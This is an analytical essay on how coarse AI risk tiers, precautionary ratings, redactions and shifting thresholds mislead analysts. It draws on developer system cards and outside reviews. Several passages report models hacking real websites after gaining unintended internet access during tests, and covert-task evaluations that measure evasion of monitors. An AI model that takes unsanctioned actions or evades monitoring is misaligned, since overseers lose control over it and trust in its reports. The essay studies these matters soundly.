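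Even if the evaluator were undecided equally often about models above and below the cut-off, this indecision would not be CAR for the latent score θ. CAR would require the evaluator to be undecided as often about a very weak model as about one right at the cut-off. In the table, 40% of all models are close to the cut-off, but among the 34 models with an undecided report, 28 (82%) are. An undecided report is therefore evidence that the score is near the cut-off, and an analyst who records it as "any score" loses that evidence.

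Evaluators may also find it easier to prove that a model is above a threshold than below it, or the reverse, and the easier side probably differs between areas. In cybersecurity, a model can demonstrate its ability by breaking into a well-protected system, as Astra did. Failure proves less, since the model might have succeeded with a better set-up. Thorough testing should therefore settle many cases above the threshold and leave more doubt about those below. In biology, nobody can ethically test whether a novice could make a weapon. Substitutes such as laboratory trials are slow and, in Anthropic's experience, ambiguous, so doubt can persist even about very capable models. If this is right, an undecided rating should usually raise a reader's estimate of a model's capability more in biology than at the end of a thorough cybersecurity evaluation.

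The August notice about Astra came at the start of such an evaluation. OpenAI wrote it because preliminary results were strong, and probably would not have written one for a weaker model. A reader on August 7 therefore had reason to think Critical more likely than before, although the notice formally left both possibilities open. The outcome fits this reasoning, but a single case is weak support.

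Precautions can prolong uncertainty about a model's danger level. Anthropic says in both cards that when suitable safeguards are already in place, it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is sensible, but it means that the models most likely to be above a threshold may get the least effort to confirm it. The uncertainty also carries over from one model to the next. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the CB-1 label partly because it was stronger than models that already had it, and the same reasoning would apply to any stronger successor. A developer could go years without publishing {above}, which is the situation in which CAR is impossible.

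### Precaution as a reason to act

None of this makes precautionary ratings a mistake. Their main purpose is to decide which safeguards a model gets, and for that, a developer needs only a rough idea of the probability. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit and missing ones cost 20 on average. If q is the probability that a model is above the threshold, the developer should apply the safeguards when

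20q > 1 − q,

that is, when q is more than 1/21, or about 5%. In the example with 58 undecided models, it makes no difference to this decision whether q is 30% or 52%. Protecting all 58 wastes 28 units, and protecting none of them costs 600. The policy is clearly right, even though counting those 58 models as High nearly doubles the true share.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it was certain of the model's danger level. When it published the August notice, it was already isolating test environments more strictly and monitoring the model's actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It was also pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. The finding that Astra was Critical came 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, people inside the company would have been working with a Critical model under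 weaker controls.

A cautious label protects people only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

A precautionary rating is also less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to urge other companies and governments to act, but it found that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can justify protecting its own model by saying it cannot rule out the danger, but it usually needs a stronger claim to ask a competitor to accept similar burdens.

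Developers can act cautiously without raising the rating. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but still restricted access to their advanced biology capabilities. It also placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers, wrote that the model was getting closer to the upper one, and added safeguards against harmful hacking. Analysts can use these statements more easily than a precautionary High because Anthropic kept its judgement about each model separate from its decision about how to treat it. OpenAI could do the same for Astra in biology by publishing "undecided" as its finding and "High" as its standard of protection.

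Developers may also choose the safeguards they want and fit the rating to them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a leading developer to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold, even if it technically had not. He also expects the developer to change the threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would like developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. If he is right about how developers behave, a rating partly reflects how worried the developer is, and an analyst cannot assume it follows from the published definition.

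### Ratings that rise because evaluators know less

A developer can also raise its rating of overall risk without finding that a model has become more dangerous. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the September card, Anthropic wrote that it had done so because of uncertainty, although its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation" for the models in the report.

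This can be perfectly rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if a company's safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. If the company is 95% confident in the argument, the overall risk is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006.

If its confidence drops to 80%, the overall risk is

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021.

The risk has risen about three and a half times, although the company still thinks the argument is probably sound and has not changed its risk estimate for that case.

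The incidents gave Anthropic reason to be less confident. According to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after a similar problem at OpenAI. This long delay weakened its case for low risk, which rested partly on the claim that it would notice if its models misbehaved. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the company's arguments, agreed that the uncertainty justified a rating of "low".

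An analyst who used this rating to track the models' capabilities would be misled. The rating went up because Anthropic trusted its own evidence less. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its first model to outperform Claude Mythos Preview on its tests of covert capabilities. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without detection, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well. But the rating stayed at "low", partly because Anthropic had started using a stronger model to monitor for such behaviour.

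Anthropic also does not raise a rating every time it becomes less certain. In the same August report, it kept its rating of the risks from automated research at "low", although it was less confident in that assessment than before. Its confidence fell because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs that research might be speeding up.

Worse tests can raise capability ratings in the same way. Suppose the tests in the 100-model example become too easy, so the evaluator can clear only 21 of the 70 models below the threshold instead of 42. This leaves her undecided about 79 models instead of 58. If she rates all of them High, the share of models rated High rises from 58% to 79%, although their capabilities haven't changed. Each undecided rating also becomes weaker evidence of danger, since only 30 of the 79 models, or 38%, are above the threshold.

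Finally, an apparent rise can be a mistake. In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. Someone who compiled ratings from the original summaries would have dated the increase to June, two months before Anthropic made it.

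## Cut-offs that differ between developers or change over time

A tier can also mean different things at different companies, or at one company in different years. Suppose every developer could observe its models' latent scores and applied fixed cut-offs to them. Each developer's ratings would then be coarsened at random (CAR), but an analyst who combined them could still get the wrong answer.

The top tiers for biology differ between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can rate a model Critical because it enables an expert to develop a new threat. To reach the top tier in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Going by the wording alone, a model that helps such specialists but cannot replace them might be Critical at OpenAI but below Anthropic's top tier.

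### Two developers and three levels

In this invented example, developer A puts its cut-off between levels 1 and 2, and developer B puts its cut-off between levels 2 and 3. A's models are weaker overall.

| True level | A's models | A's report | B's models | B's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | {1} | 10 | {1, 2} |
| 2 | 30 | {2, 3} | 30 | {1, 2} |
| 3 | 10 | {2, 3} | 60 | {3} |

Of the 200 models, 60 are at level 2, which is 30%. An analyst who pools the ratings without noting the developer has 60 reports of {1}, 40 of {2, 3}, 40 of {1, 2} and 60 of {3}. The face-value likelihood is

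p₁⁶⁰ × (p₂ + p₃)⁴⁰ × (p₁ + p₂)⁴⁰ × p₃⁶⁰.

Since p₂ + p₃ = 1 − p₁, the first two factors are largest when p₁ is 60%. Likewise, the last two are largest when p₃ is 60%. The shares must add up to 100%, so p₁ and p₃ can't both be 60%, and the best fit gives levels 1 and 3 half the models each and level 2 none. This likelihood is about three billion times higher at those shares than at the true shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. More models in the same proportions would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

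CAR fails because the choice of scale is related to the score. Half of the level 2 models are reported as {1, 2}, compared with 10 of the 70 level 1 models. If each developer had 35, 30 and 35 models at the three levels, the scale would be unrelated to the score, as it was when the archivist tossed a coin. The pooled likelihood would then give the right shares.

Treating the developers separately restores CAR, because within each company each level leads to exactly one report. But A's ratings show only that 40% of its models are at level 2 or 3, and B's show only that 40% of its models are at level 1 or 2. The share at level 2 could therefore be anything from 0 to 40% at either company, and the same range applies overall. This range is wide, but it follows from the ratings alone, whereas the pooled estimate of 0% depends on a false assumption.

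Rating some models on both scales would narrow the range. If someone applied B's cut-off to a random 20 of A's 40 models in {2, 3}, about 15 would fall below it, which would suggest that A has about 30 models at level 2. Real companies would probably need an outside evaluator who could test both companies' models.

### Thresholds that move as models improve

A single developer can cause the same error by raising a cut-off as its models get stronger. If A's models were a company's releases from one year and B's were its releases from the next, pooling the two years would again put 0% at level 2.

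Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research in February 2026. According to GovAI, the old policy had two thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The new policy kept only the higher threshold, defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. A model can therefore now be rated "below the threshold" even if it would have crossed the old lower one.

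Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wanted an intermediate threshold. He quoted estimates from AI models that put the speed-up at the time between 9% and about 30%, while the new threshold required 100%. These estimates are little more than guesses, but they suggest how much the speed-up can vary within the lower tier. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

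The wording of the remaining threshold changed twice more. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity need not double progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

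In July, Anthropic addressed the possibility that AI speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the combined gain would now be threefold a year without AI and is ninefold with it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9). But if the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was also ninefold a year, overall progress is no faster than it used to be, and Anthropic does not count the threshold as met. The company wrote that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

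The threshold for new weapons changed too. The February text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, required potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, and the current text requires consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. That lowers the bar for severity, but the current text also requires that the model substitute for scarce specialists, so an analyst should not assume that the new threshold is higher or lower overall.

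OpenAI kept its definition of Critical in biology but changed the tests for it. Three of the four tests it used for Astra were new, and OpenAI expects to change their preliminary thresholds as it learns more. A later model with the same scores could therefore get a different rating.

The company made the change easier to follow by publishing results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tests and on two it was retiring. Sol scored higher than Astra on both retired tests (7.6% against 0.0% on protein binding and 13.7% against 11.27% on DNA design). Astra led by 0.40 to 0.30 on the new protein test, and the two were almost level on the new coronavirus test. The switch therefore affected which model looked stronger, but it did not affect their ratings because both were below the threshold on all four tests.

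### Documented changes and hidden reasons

An analyst can handle a cut-off that changes over time if she knows which version of the scale each rating used. If the cut-off was c₁ in the first year and d₁ in the second, a rating of "at or above" contributes P(θ ≥ c₁) to the likelihood in the first year and P(θ ≥ d₁) in the second. She must also let the distribution of scores differ between the years, for the same reason that she modelled developers A and B separately.

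This no longer works if the developer moves the cut-off because of a result it does not publish. Suppose that 90 models are spread equally over three levels, and that a developer normally reports {1} or {2, 3}. Whenever a private test shows that a model is at level 2, there is a 50% chance that the developer raises the threshold for that model and reports {1, 2}. The analyst receives 30 reports of {1}, 15 of {1, 2} and 45 of {2, 3}. The face-value likelihood is

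p₁³⁰ × (p₁ + p₂)¹⁵ × (p₂ + p₃)⁴⁵,

which is largest at 40%, 60% and 0%. The 30 strongest models have vanished from the estimate. Every report is true and every change of threshold is on record, but the analyst doesn't know that {1, 2} now always means level 2.

The real changes fall somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI wrote that it was already working on replacements for the retired biology tests before it began testing Astra, so Astra's results cannot have prompted that work. Anthropic's models were getting close to the lower research threshold when the company removed it, according to the public record. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but added that ruling out that it did was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgements than it liked. An analyst can take this into account because Anthropic published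 it.

The July revision is harder to assess. Anthropic attributed it to issues raised in discussion, and listed the changed thresholds in its August Risk Report. But it took effect a week before July 15, the date on which METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether internal estimates of the speed-up prompted the discussion. The revision may only have fixed a real ambiguity, and no public evidence shows otherwise.

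### Reasons not to declare a threshold reached

A developer can also move a cut-off in practice without changing its definition. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that the company had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive could have led to a misleading picture of the risk.

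Holden Karnofsky led the work on the February rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring the opposite could have been extremely damaging to the company and brought little public benefit. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he also volunteered evidence against his employer's earlier ratings.

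A small model shows what such pressure can do. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for any wrong rating and K units whenever it declares a threshold reached, whether rightly or not. If q is the probability that the model has reached it, the developer prefers to declare when

q > K + (1 − q), or q > (1 + K)/2.

With K = 0, the developer declares the threshold reached once the probability passes 50%. With K = 0.6, it waits for 80%, so "not reached" now includes models that have probably reached the threshold, even though nobody in this example lies or misreads a test.

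The consequences of declaring that a model has reached a threshold probably differ between tiers. Anthropic already has the protections that its lower threshold for biological weapons requires, so treating another model as having reached it adds little burden. Before the rewrite, crossing one of the highest thresholds could have meant stopping development. Developers may therefore overstate capabilities at low thresholds and understate them at high ones. Anthropic's recent ratings fit this pattern, since it treated the lower threshold as reached as a precaution and judged, with some uncertainty, that the higher one was not. But the ratings also fit a model whose capabilities really lie between the two thresholds.

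One remedy is to reduce the consequences of declaring that a threshold has been reached. Anthropic's current policy no longer implies that the company will pause. Reaching the research threshold instead commits the company to goals such as ambitious security projects, fuller records of its AI development and systematic alignment assessments. Karnofsky expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't have excessive consequences.

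Revising thresholds has other benefits. Researchers at GovAI don't expect today's frameworks to remain suitable as models change, and they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. Anthropic found its preset levels far more ambiguous than it had expected, and keeping an ambiguous definition for consistency would lead to more misclassified models. A new cut-off can also be more informative, because once every frontier model has passed the old one, a rating of "above" no longer distinguishes between them.

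In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objected that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Mowshowitz thought that almost any decision would now depend on trusting Anthropic. These critics are right about thresholds as promises, but when thresholds are used as measurements, it matters more that the company keeps the old definitions public and, for a while, rates new models on both scales. Anthropic does the first, and has published marked-up changes for most of its recent revisions.

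Events in November 2026 offer a first, weak test of the remedy. According to Zinner, an early version of Anthropic's share prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On November 6, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build.

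Under the old policy, the same declaration could have forced a pause, so the timing fits Karnofsky's argument. But companies about to sell shares also have legal reasons to disclose risks, and those may have mattered more. Lighter consequences also don't guarantee that a rating is well supported. The first Risk Report, published with the February rewrite, put the catastrophic risk from automated research at "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

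### Why a certifier might prefer coarse grades

Economists have studied why people who know an exact quality publish only a grade. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri considered a certifier with no competitors, who can find out how good a seller's product is and chooses both a fee and what to tell buyers. In a simple version, qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. The certifier charges slightly less than 0.5 and tells buyers only that the seller bought a certificate. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller buys one, so buyers learn nothing about quality. Each product then sells for 0.5, and almost all of that goes to the certifier. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

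Coarse grades can also serve the public, as Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen argued in *Coarse Grades* (2018) for certifiers who want to inform buyers but can't force anyone to apply. Suppose qualities are spread evenly, as before, and applying costs a seller 0.4. With exact grades, only sellers with products of quality 0.8 or more apply, because a product at exactly 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is also the average quality of uncertified products. With a pass mark of 0.5, everyone in the top half applies, because passing products are worth 0.75 on average and earn 0.35 after the cost, compared with 0.25 for the rest.

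Buyers' average squared error is 0.043 with exact grades and 0.021 with pass-or-fail grades. Pass-or-fail grades hide differences among the best products, but they attract many more middling ones.

In its study of research acceleration at Anthropic, METR similarly received access to private data in return for giving Anthropic a right of redaction. If Anthropic would have refused access without that right, a coarse public conclusion based on good evidence was better than a detailed one based on little evidence. The economic models are an imperfect comparison, since METR was not grading products for sale. In both models, everyone wants a high grade and a separate certifier awards it, whereas AI developers mostly rate their own models, and a high capability rating can attract customers but also bring burdensome obligations.

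### When withholding detail is evidence

Some theories of disclosure need no certifier. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who can stay silent or vague but cannot lie. If disclosure is free and buyers know what kind of information the seller is withholding, sceptical buyers can make the seller disclose all of it.

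Suppose again that the High tier of an AI rating contains four equally likely scores, 1 to 4, and that a developer wants readers to think its model is weak. At face value, a bare "High" suggests a score of 2.5, so a developer whose model scores 1 would rather publish the exact score. Readers who know this raise their estimate for a bare "High" to 3, so a developer whose model scores 2 publishes as well. The estimate then rises to 3.5, and a developer whose model scores 3 publishes too. Only a model that scores 4 is left with a bare "High", so readers can infer its exact score even though the developer didn't publish it.

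If publishing an exact score is as bad for the developer as appearing 0.8 points more capable, the process stops earlier. A developer with a score of 3 would appear only 0.5 points less capable by distinguishing itself from one with a score of 4, so neither publishes its exact score. A bare "High" then means {3, 4}. Readers who interpret it that way can take it at face value, because the possible reports, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, no longer overlap. Readers who interpret it as {1, 2, 3, 4} still underestimate the model.

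Developers often have no exact score to publish. Suppose that publishing is free again, but that for a random half of the models, testing establishes only that they are High. Developers with a known score of 3 or 4 can now hide among those with no exact score. Out of 80 models, 60 get a bare "High", with 10 each at levels 1 and 2 and 20 each at levels 3 and 4. Their average score is 2.8, so a bare "High" is still evidence of a stronger model, but much weaker evidence than before.

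All these results depend on what the developer wants readers to believe. If it wants to impress customers, the argument reverses, and a "High" rating without a score implies a score of 1 when disclosure is free and every developer knows its score. Real developers have to satisfy customers, investors, regulators and worried members of the public with the same system card. They also make holistic judgements that outsiders can't verify, and readers often don't know which tests a developer ran. Sceptical readers therefore can't rely on the simple theory to infer a missing score.

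### Redacted results

With redactions, readers at least know that something is missing. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, and the company aims to give a brief reason. The possible reasons it lists are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and some of these probably depend on capability more than others. A staff member's privacy has little to do with how strong a model is, but a dangerous experiment is more likely to need hiding if it succeeded, and a research method is more valuable to rivals if it works. If the stated reasons are specific enough, an analyst could treat redactions for privacy as roughly CAR and be more suspicious of the others.

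Suppose that large and small research speed-ups are equally likely, and that a company heavily redacts 80% of its reports about large ones and 40% of its reports about small ones. A heavily redacted report then raises the probability of a large speed-up from 50% to 67%. These rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate the real ones.

Redactions are less of a problem when an independent reviewer has drawn its own conclusion from the hidden evidence. In its study of research acceleration, METR could disclose whether a finding depended heavily on hidden material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Since METR had weighed the redacted evidence, a reader who trusts its judgement should not adjust much for the redactions. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts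 might have reached a different conclusion from it.

A right to block publication is potentially worse, because readers may never learn that a review existed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they judged its monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

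Anthropic requires a full outside review only of reports that are "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, decides whether a report meets that definition. The trust can also request a review in other cases, and at least 200 employees see the full text and can object. But the requirement covers only models that Anthropic itself rates as past the research threshold. If the requirement is read literally, November's declaration may not trigger it, because the declaration concerned future models.

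## What averages, shares and trends of tiers get wrong

A summary of tiers can mislead even when the latent scores are known, the cut-offs are shared and no reports are undecided. Under these conditions, the coarsening mechanism is ignorable for an analyst who uses the likelihood, but people who summarise ratings rarely use it. They count the models rated High, average the tiers, or compare this year's ratings with last year's. These naive tier statistics depend on where the cut-offs lie as well as on how capable the models are.

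### Two developers and one cut-off

In this invented example, developer A's latent scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Developer B's have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. B's typical model is a little stronger, but more of A's models are very weak or very strong. The High tier starts at a score of 1 and the Critical tier at 2.

If the capability scores of a developer's models are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of its models at or above a cut-off c is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z.

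| Statistic | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latent score | 0 | 0.2 |
| Share at High or above | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Share at Critical | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| Mean tier code (0, 1 or 2) | 0.181 | 0.055 |

A's mean tier code is more than three times B's, although B has the higher mean score. If High started at −0.5 instead, B would appear to be ahead, even though the models are the same. The shares at High or above would be 69% for A and 92% for B, and the mean tier codes would be 0.71 and 0.92.

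The two shares are equal, at about 34%, when the cut-off is 0.4. Any higher cut-off puts A ahead, and any lower one puts B ahead. Developers set danger thresholds well above the ability of an ordinary model, at least at first, so early counts of High models mostly reflect how far each developer's best models are from its typical ones. The count correctly shows which developer has more models above that threshold, but it is a poor guide to whose models are more capable in general.

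The numbers assigned to the tiers can also reverse a ranking of averages. Suppose one developer has 4 models below High and 6 at High, while another has 7 below High, 1 at High and 2 at Critical. If the tiers are coded 0, 1 and 2, the first developer has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5. If Critical is coded as 3, the second does, 0.7 to 0.6. The tier definitions give no reason to code Critical as 2 rather than 3.

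### Gaps and trends

Now suppose that A and B both improve, and that every model's score rises by 0.5. The difference between their means is still 0.2.

| Share at or above the cut-off | Cut-off at 1 | Cut-off at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A before | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| A after | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| B before | 5.5% | 91.9% |
| B after | 27.4% | 99.2% |

With the cut-off at 1, B seems to improve faster than A. Its share rises by 22 points and A's by 15, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 3. With the cut-off at −0.5, A's share rises by 15 points and B's by only 7. The share changes only when a model crosses the cut-off, so its growth depends on how many models started just below it. For the cut-off at 1, 22% of B's models started between 0.5 and 1, compared with 15% of A's.

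American schools faced this problem under the No Child Left Behind Act, which required states to report the percentage of pupils who scored at or above a "proficient" cut-off. Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, showed that these percentages give an unrepresentative picture of trends in test scores, gaps between groups, and changes in those gaps. The distortions can be large, and an analyst who has only the percentages cannot predict or easily correct them. Ho also criticised the incentive for schools to focus on pupils near the cut-off, because progress by other pupils leaves the percentage unchanged.

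### Progress inside a tier

For AI, the trend of most interest is often across a single developer's successive models, and their tier can stay the same while their ability changes greatly. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' results on these challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Neither model was in the High tier for cybersecurity. In December, OpenAI was still warning that upcoming models were likely to reach that tier, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

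A chart of tiers would therefore show no progress during those three months. Some of the gain may have come from longer runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a model trained to work coherently over millions of tokens, and the company linked its recent gains in cybersecurity to longer autonomous work. A gain from longer runs would still be a real increase in capability, since an attacker could also run the model for longer.

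The High tier also covers a wide range of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol, Terra and Luna, three models of different size and price, High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's old capture-the-flag challenges had mostly become too easy, so it assembled 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved. Sol scored 96.7% on these, Terra scored between Sol and the earlier GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. These scores can't be added to the earlier series, which went from 27% to 76%, because the challenges are different.

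GPT-5.3-Codex was also rated High, so a model that failed most of these challenges has the same rating as one that solved almost all of them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the models, because OpenAI picked challenges on which GPT-5.3-Codex had done badly, and some of those failures were probably bad luck.

Outside testers disagreed about how much Sol had improved on GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had both models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Irregular found a much smaller difference. Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts at Irregular's long hacking tasks, about 3 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Because both models are rated High, the ratings alone don't reveal this disagreement.

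Less than two months after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A chart of tiers would show this as a sudden jump after a long plateau. Steady progress past a fixed cut-off would produce the same chart as an unusually large step, though Astra's other results suggest it may have been such a step.

### Recovering means and spreads from tier counts

An analyst can do better by estimating the distribution of scores behind the tiers. Reardon, Shear and colleagues (2016) did this in *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments of Continuous Test Score Distributions* for schools that publish only the number of pupils at each proficiency level. "Heteroskedastic" means that the model lets the spread of scores differ between groups.

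Applied to AI ratings, let nⱼₖ be the number of developer j's models in tier k, which runs from cₖ₋₁ to cₖ. The lowest tier has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. If developer j's scores are normal with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

log L = Σ nⱼₖ × log[Φ((cₖ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((cₖ₋₁ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)],

with the sum running over every developer and tier. The expression in square brackets is the probability that one of developer j's models falls in tier k.

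With exact shares, this method gets the right answer for A and B. The cut-offs are at 1 and 2. A's shares of 15.9% and 2.3% put them 1 and 2 standard deviations above its mean, so A's standard deviation is 1 and its mean is 0. B's shares put them 1.6 and 3.6 standard deviations above its mean. The one-unit gap between the cut-offs therefore equals two of B's standard deviations, so B's standard deviation is 0.5 and its mean is 1 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.2.

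Estimates from real counts can be far off. Only about one in 6,300 of B's models is Critical, so a sample of 40 would almost certainly contain none. Suppose it contains 38 models below High and 2 at High. The likelihood keeps rising as σ shrinks towards 0 and μ approaches 1, because a tight cluster just under the High cut-off best explains the absence of Critical models. The estimate of B's mean ends up near 1, five times the true value.

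A single cut-off would not be enough even with unlimited data. The share above it determines only (c − μ)/σ, so a low mean with a wide spread fits as well as a higher mean with a narrow one. Estimating both the mean and the spread takes at least two cut-offs, and works best when each tier contains a fair number of models. Reardon and colleagues note that if all of a group's members are in the top or bottom tier, its estimated mean is infinite. If they are all in a middle tier, the best-fitting spread is zero and the mean could be anywhere within the tier. OpenAI's recent biology ratings have this problem because GPT-5, the three GPT-5.6 models and Astra are all High.

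The method also needs a scale that every group shares. The tier counts do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Reardon and colleagues set the mean of the whole population to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. They assume that some increasing transformation, the same for every group, makes the scores normal within each group. The scores need not be normal on the test's own scale.

They checked this assumption on 18 sets of real results that had both exact scores and tiers. Eight came from a national test, with states as the groups, and ten from one state's own tests, with schools as the groups. To test the assumption separately from the loss of detail, they first divided the scores into 20 tiers. The means and spreads estimated from these tiers correlated at 0.979 or higher with those calculated from the exact scores, transformed to be as normal as possible. With the four tiers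 actually used, the estimated means were still accurate, but the estimated spreads were much less so.

They also simulated 100 groups at a time. With 100 pupils per group, the typical error in a group's mean was 0.107 standard deviations from coarsened scores, compared with about 0.094 from exact scores. With 25 pupils per group, the figures were 0.225 and 0.187. Precise and unbiased estimates of the spreads generally required at least 100 pupils per group.

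Few AI developers, if any, have rated that many models. Suppose A and B have each rated 40, and the cut-offs are conveniently placed at −0.5 and 1. The standard error of the estimated difference between their means is then about 0.21, slightly more than the true difference of 0.2. Exact scores would reduce it only to 0.18. To reduce it to 0.1, an analyst would need nearly 180 models from each developer, or 125 with exact scores, so the shortage of models is a bigger obstacle here than the coarsening.

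Even 180 models might not be enough, because the likelihood treats models as independent draws. A developer's new models build on its old ones, and ratings of different models can rest on the same evidence. OpenAI ran its hardest cybersecurity test on Sol, found it short of Critical, and applied that conclusion to Terra and Luna because they had done worse on easier tests. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but the three ratings together provide little more information about the Critical cut-off than Sol's rating alone.

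Education researchers have two remedies for small groups. Reardon and colleagues suggest making the small groups share one standard deviation, which often reduces the overall error in the estimated spreads even if the true ones differ. For A and B, this would bring back the original mistake of putting A ahead, because if both developers have the same spread, the one with more models above every cut-off must have the higher mean. Shear and Reardon, in *Using Pooled Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Improve Small-Sample Estimates*, combine several years of results, but frontier models change so much in a year that pooling would need a credible model of their progress.

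### Average capability depends on the scale

Surveys often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, which sorts a latent score into three tiers. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that such answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. One reason is that stretching some parts of the latent scale and compressing others can reverse which group has the higher average, even if everyone keeps the same place in the order and gives the same answer.

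The same can happen to A and B. Suppose the harm a model could do grows exponentially with its score θ, as exp(aθ) for some positive number a. For normally distributed scores, the average harm is exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). This is exp(a²/2) for A and exp(0.2a + a²/8) for B, so A's models are more harmful on average if a is above 0.53, meaning that each extra point on the scale multiplies the potential harm by more than about 1.7. B's models are still more capable on average if we measure capability by θ, and the tiers give no basis for choosing between the two averages.

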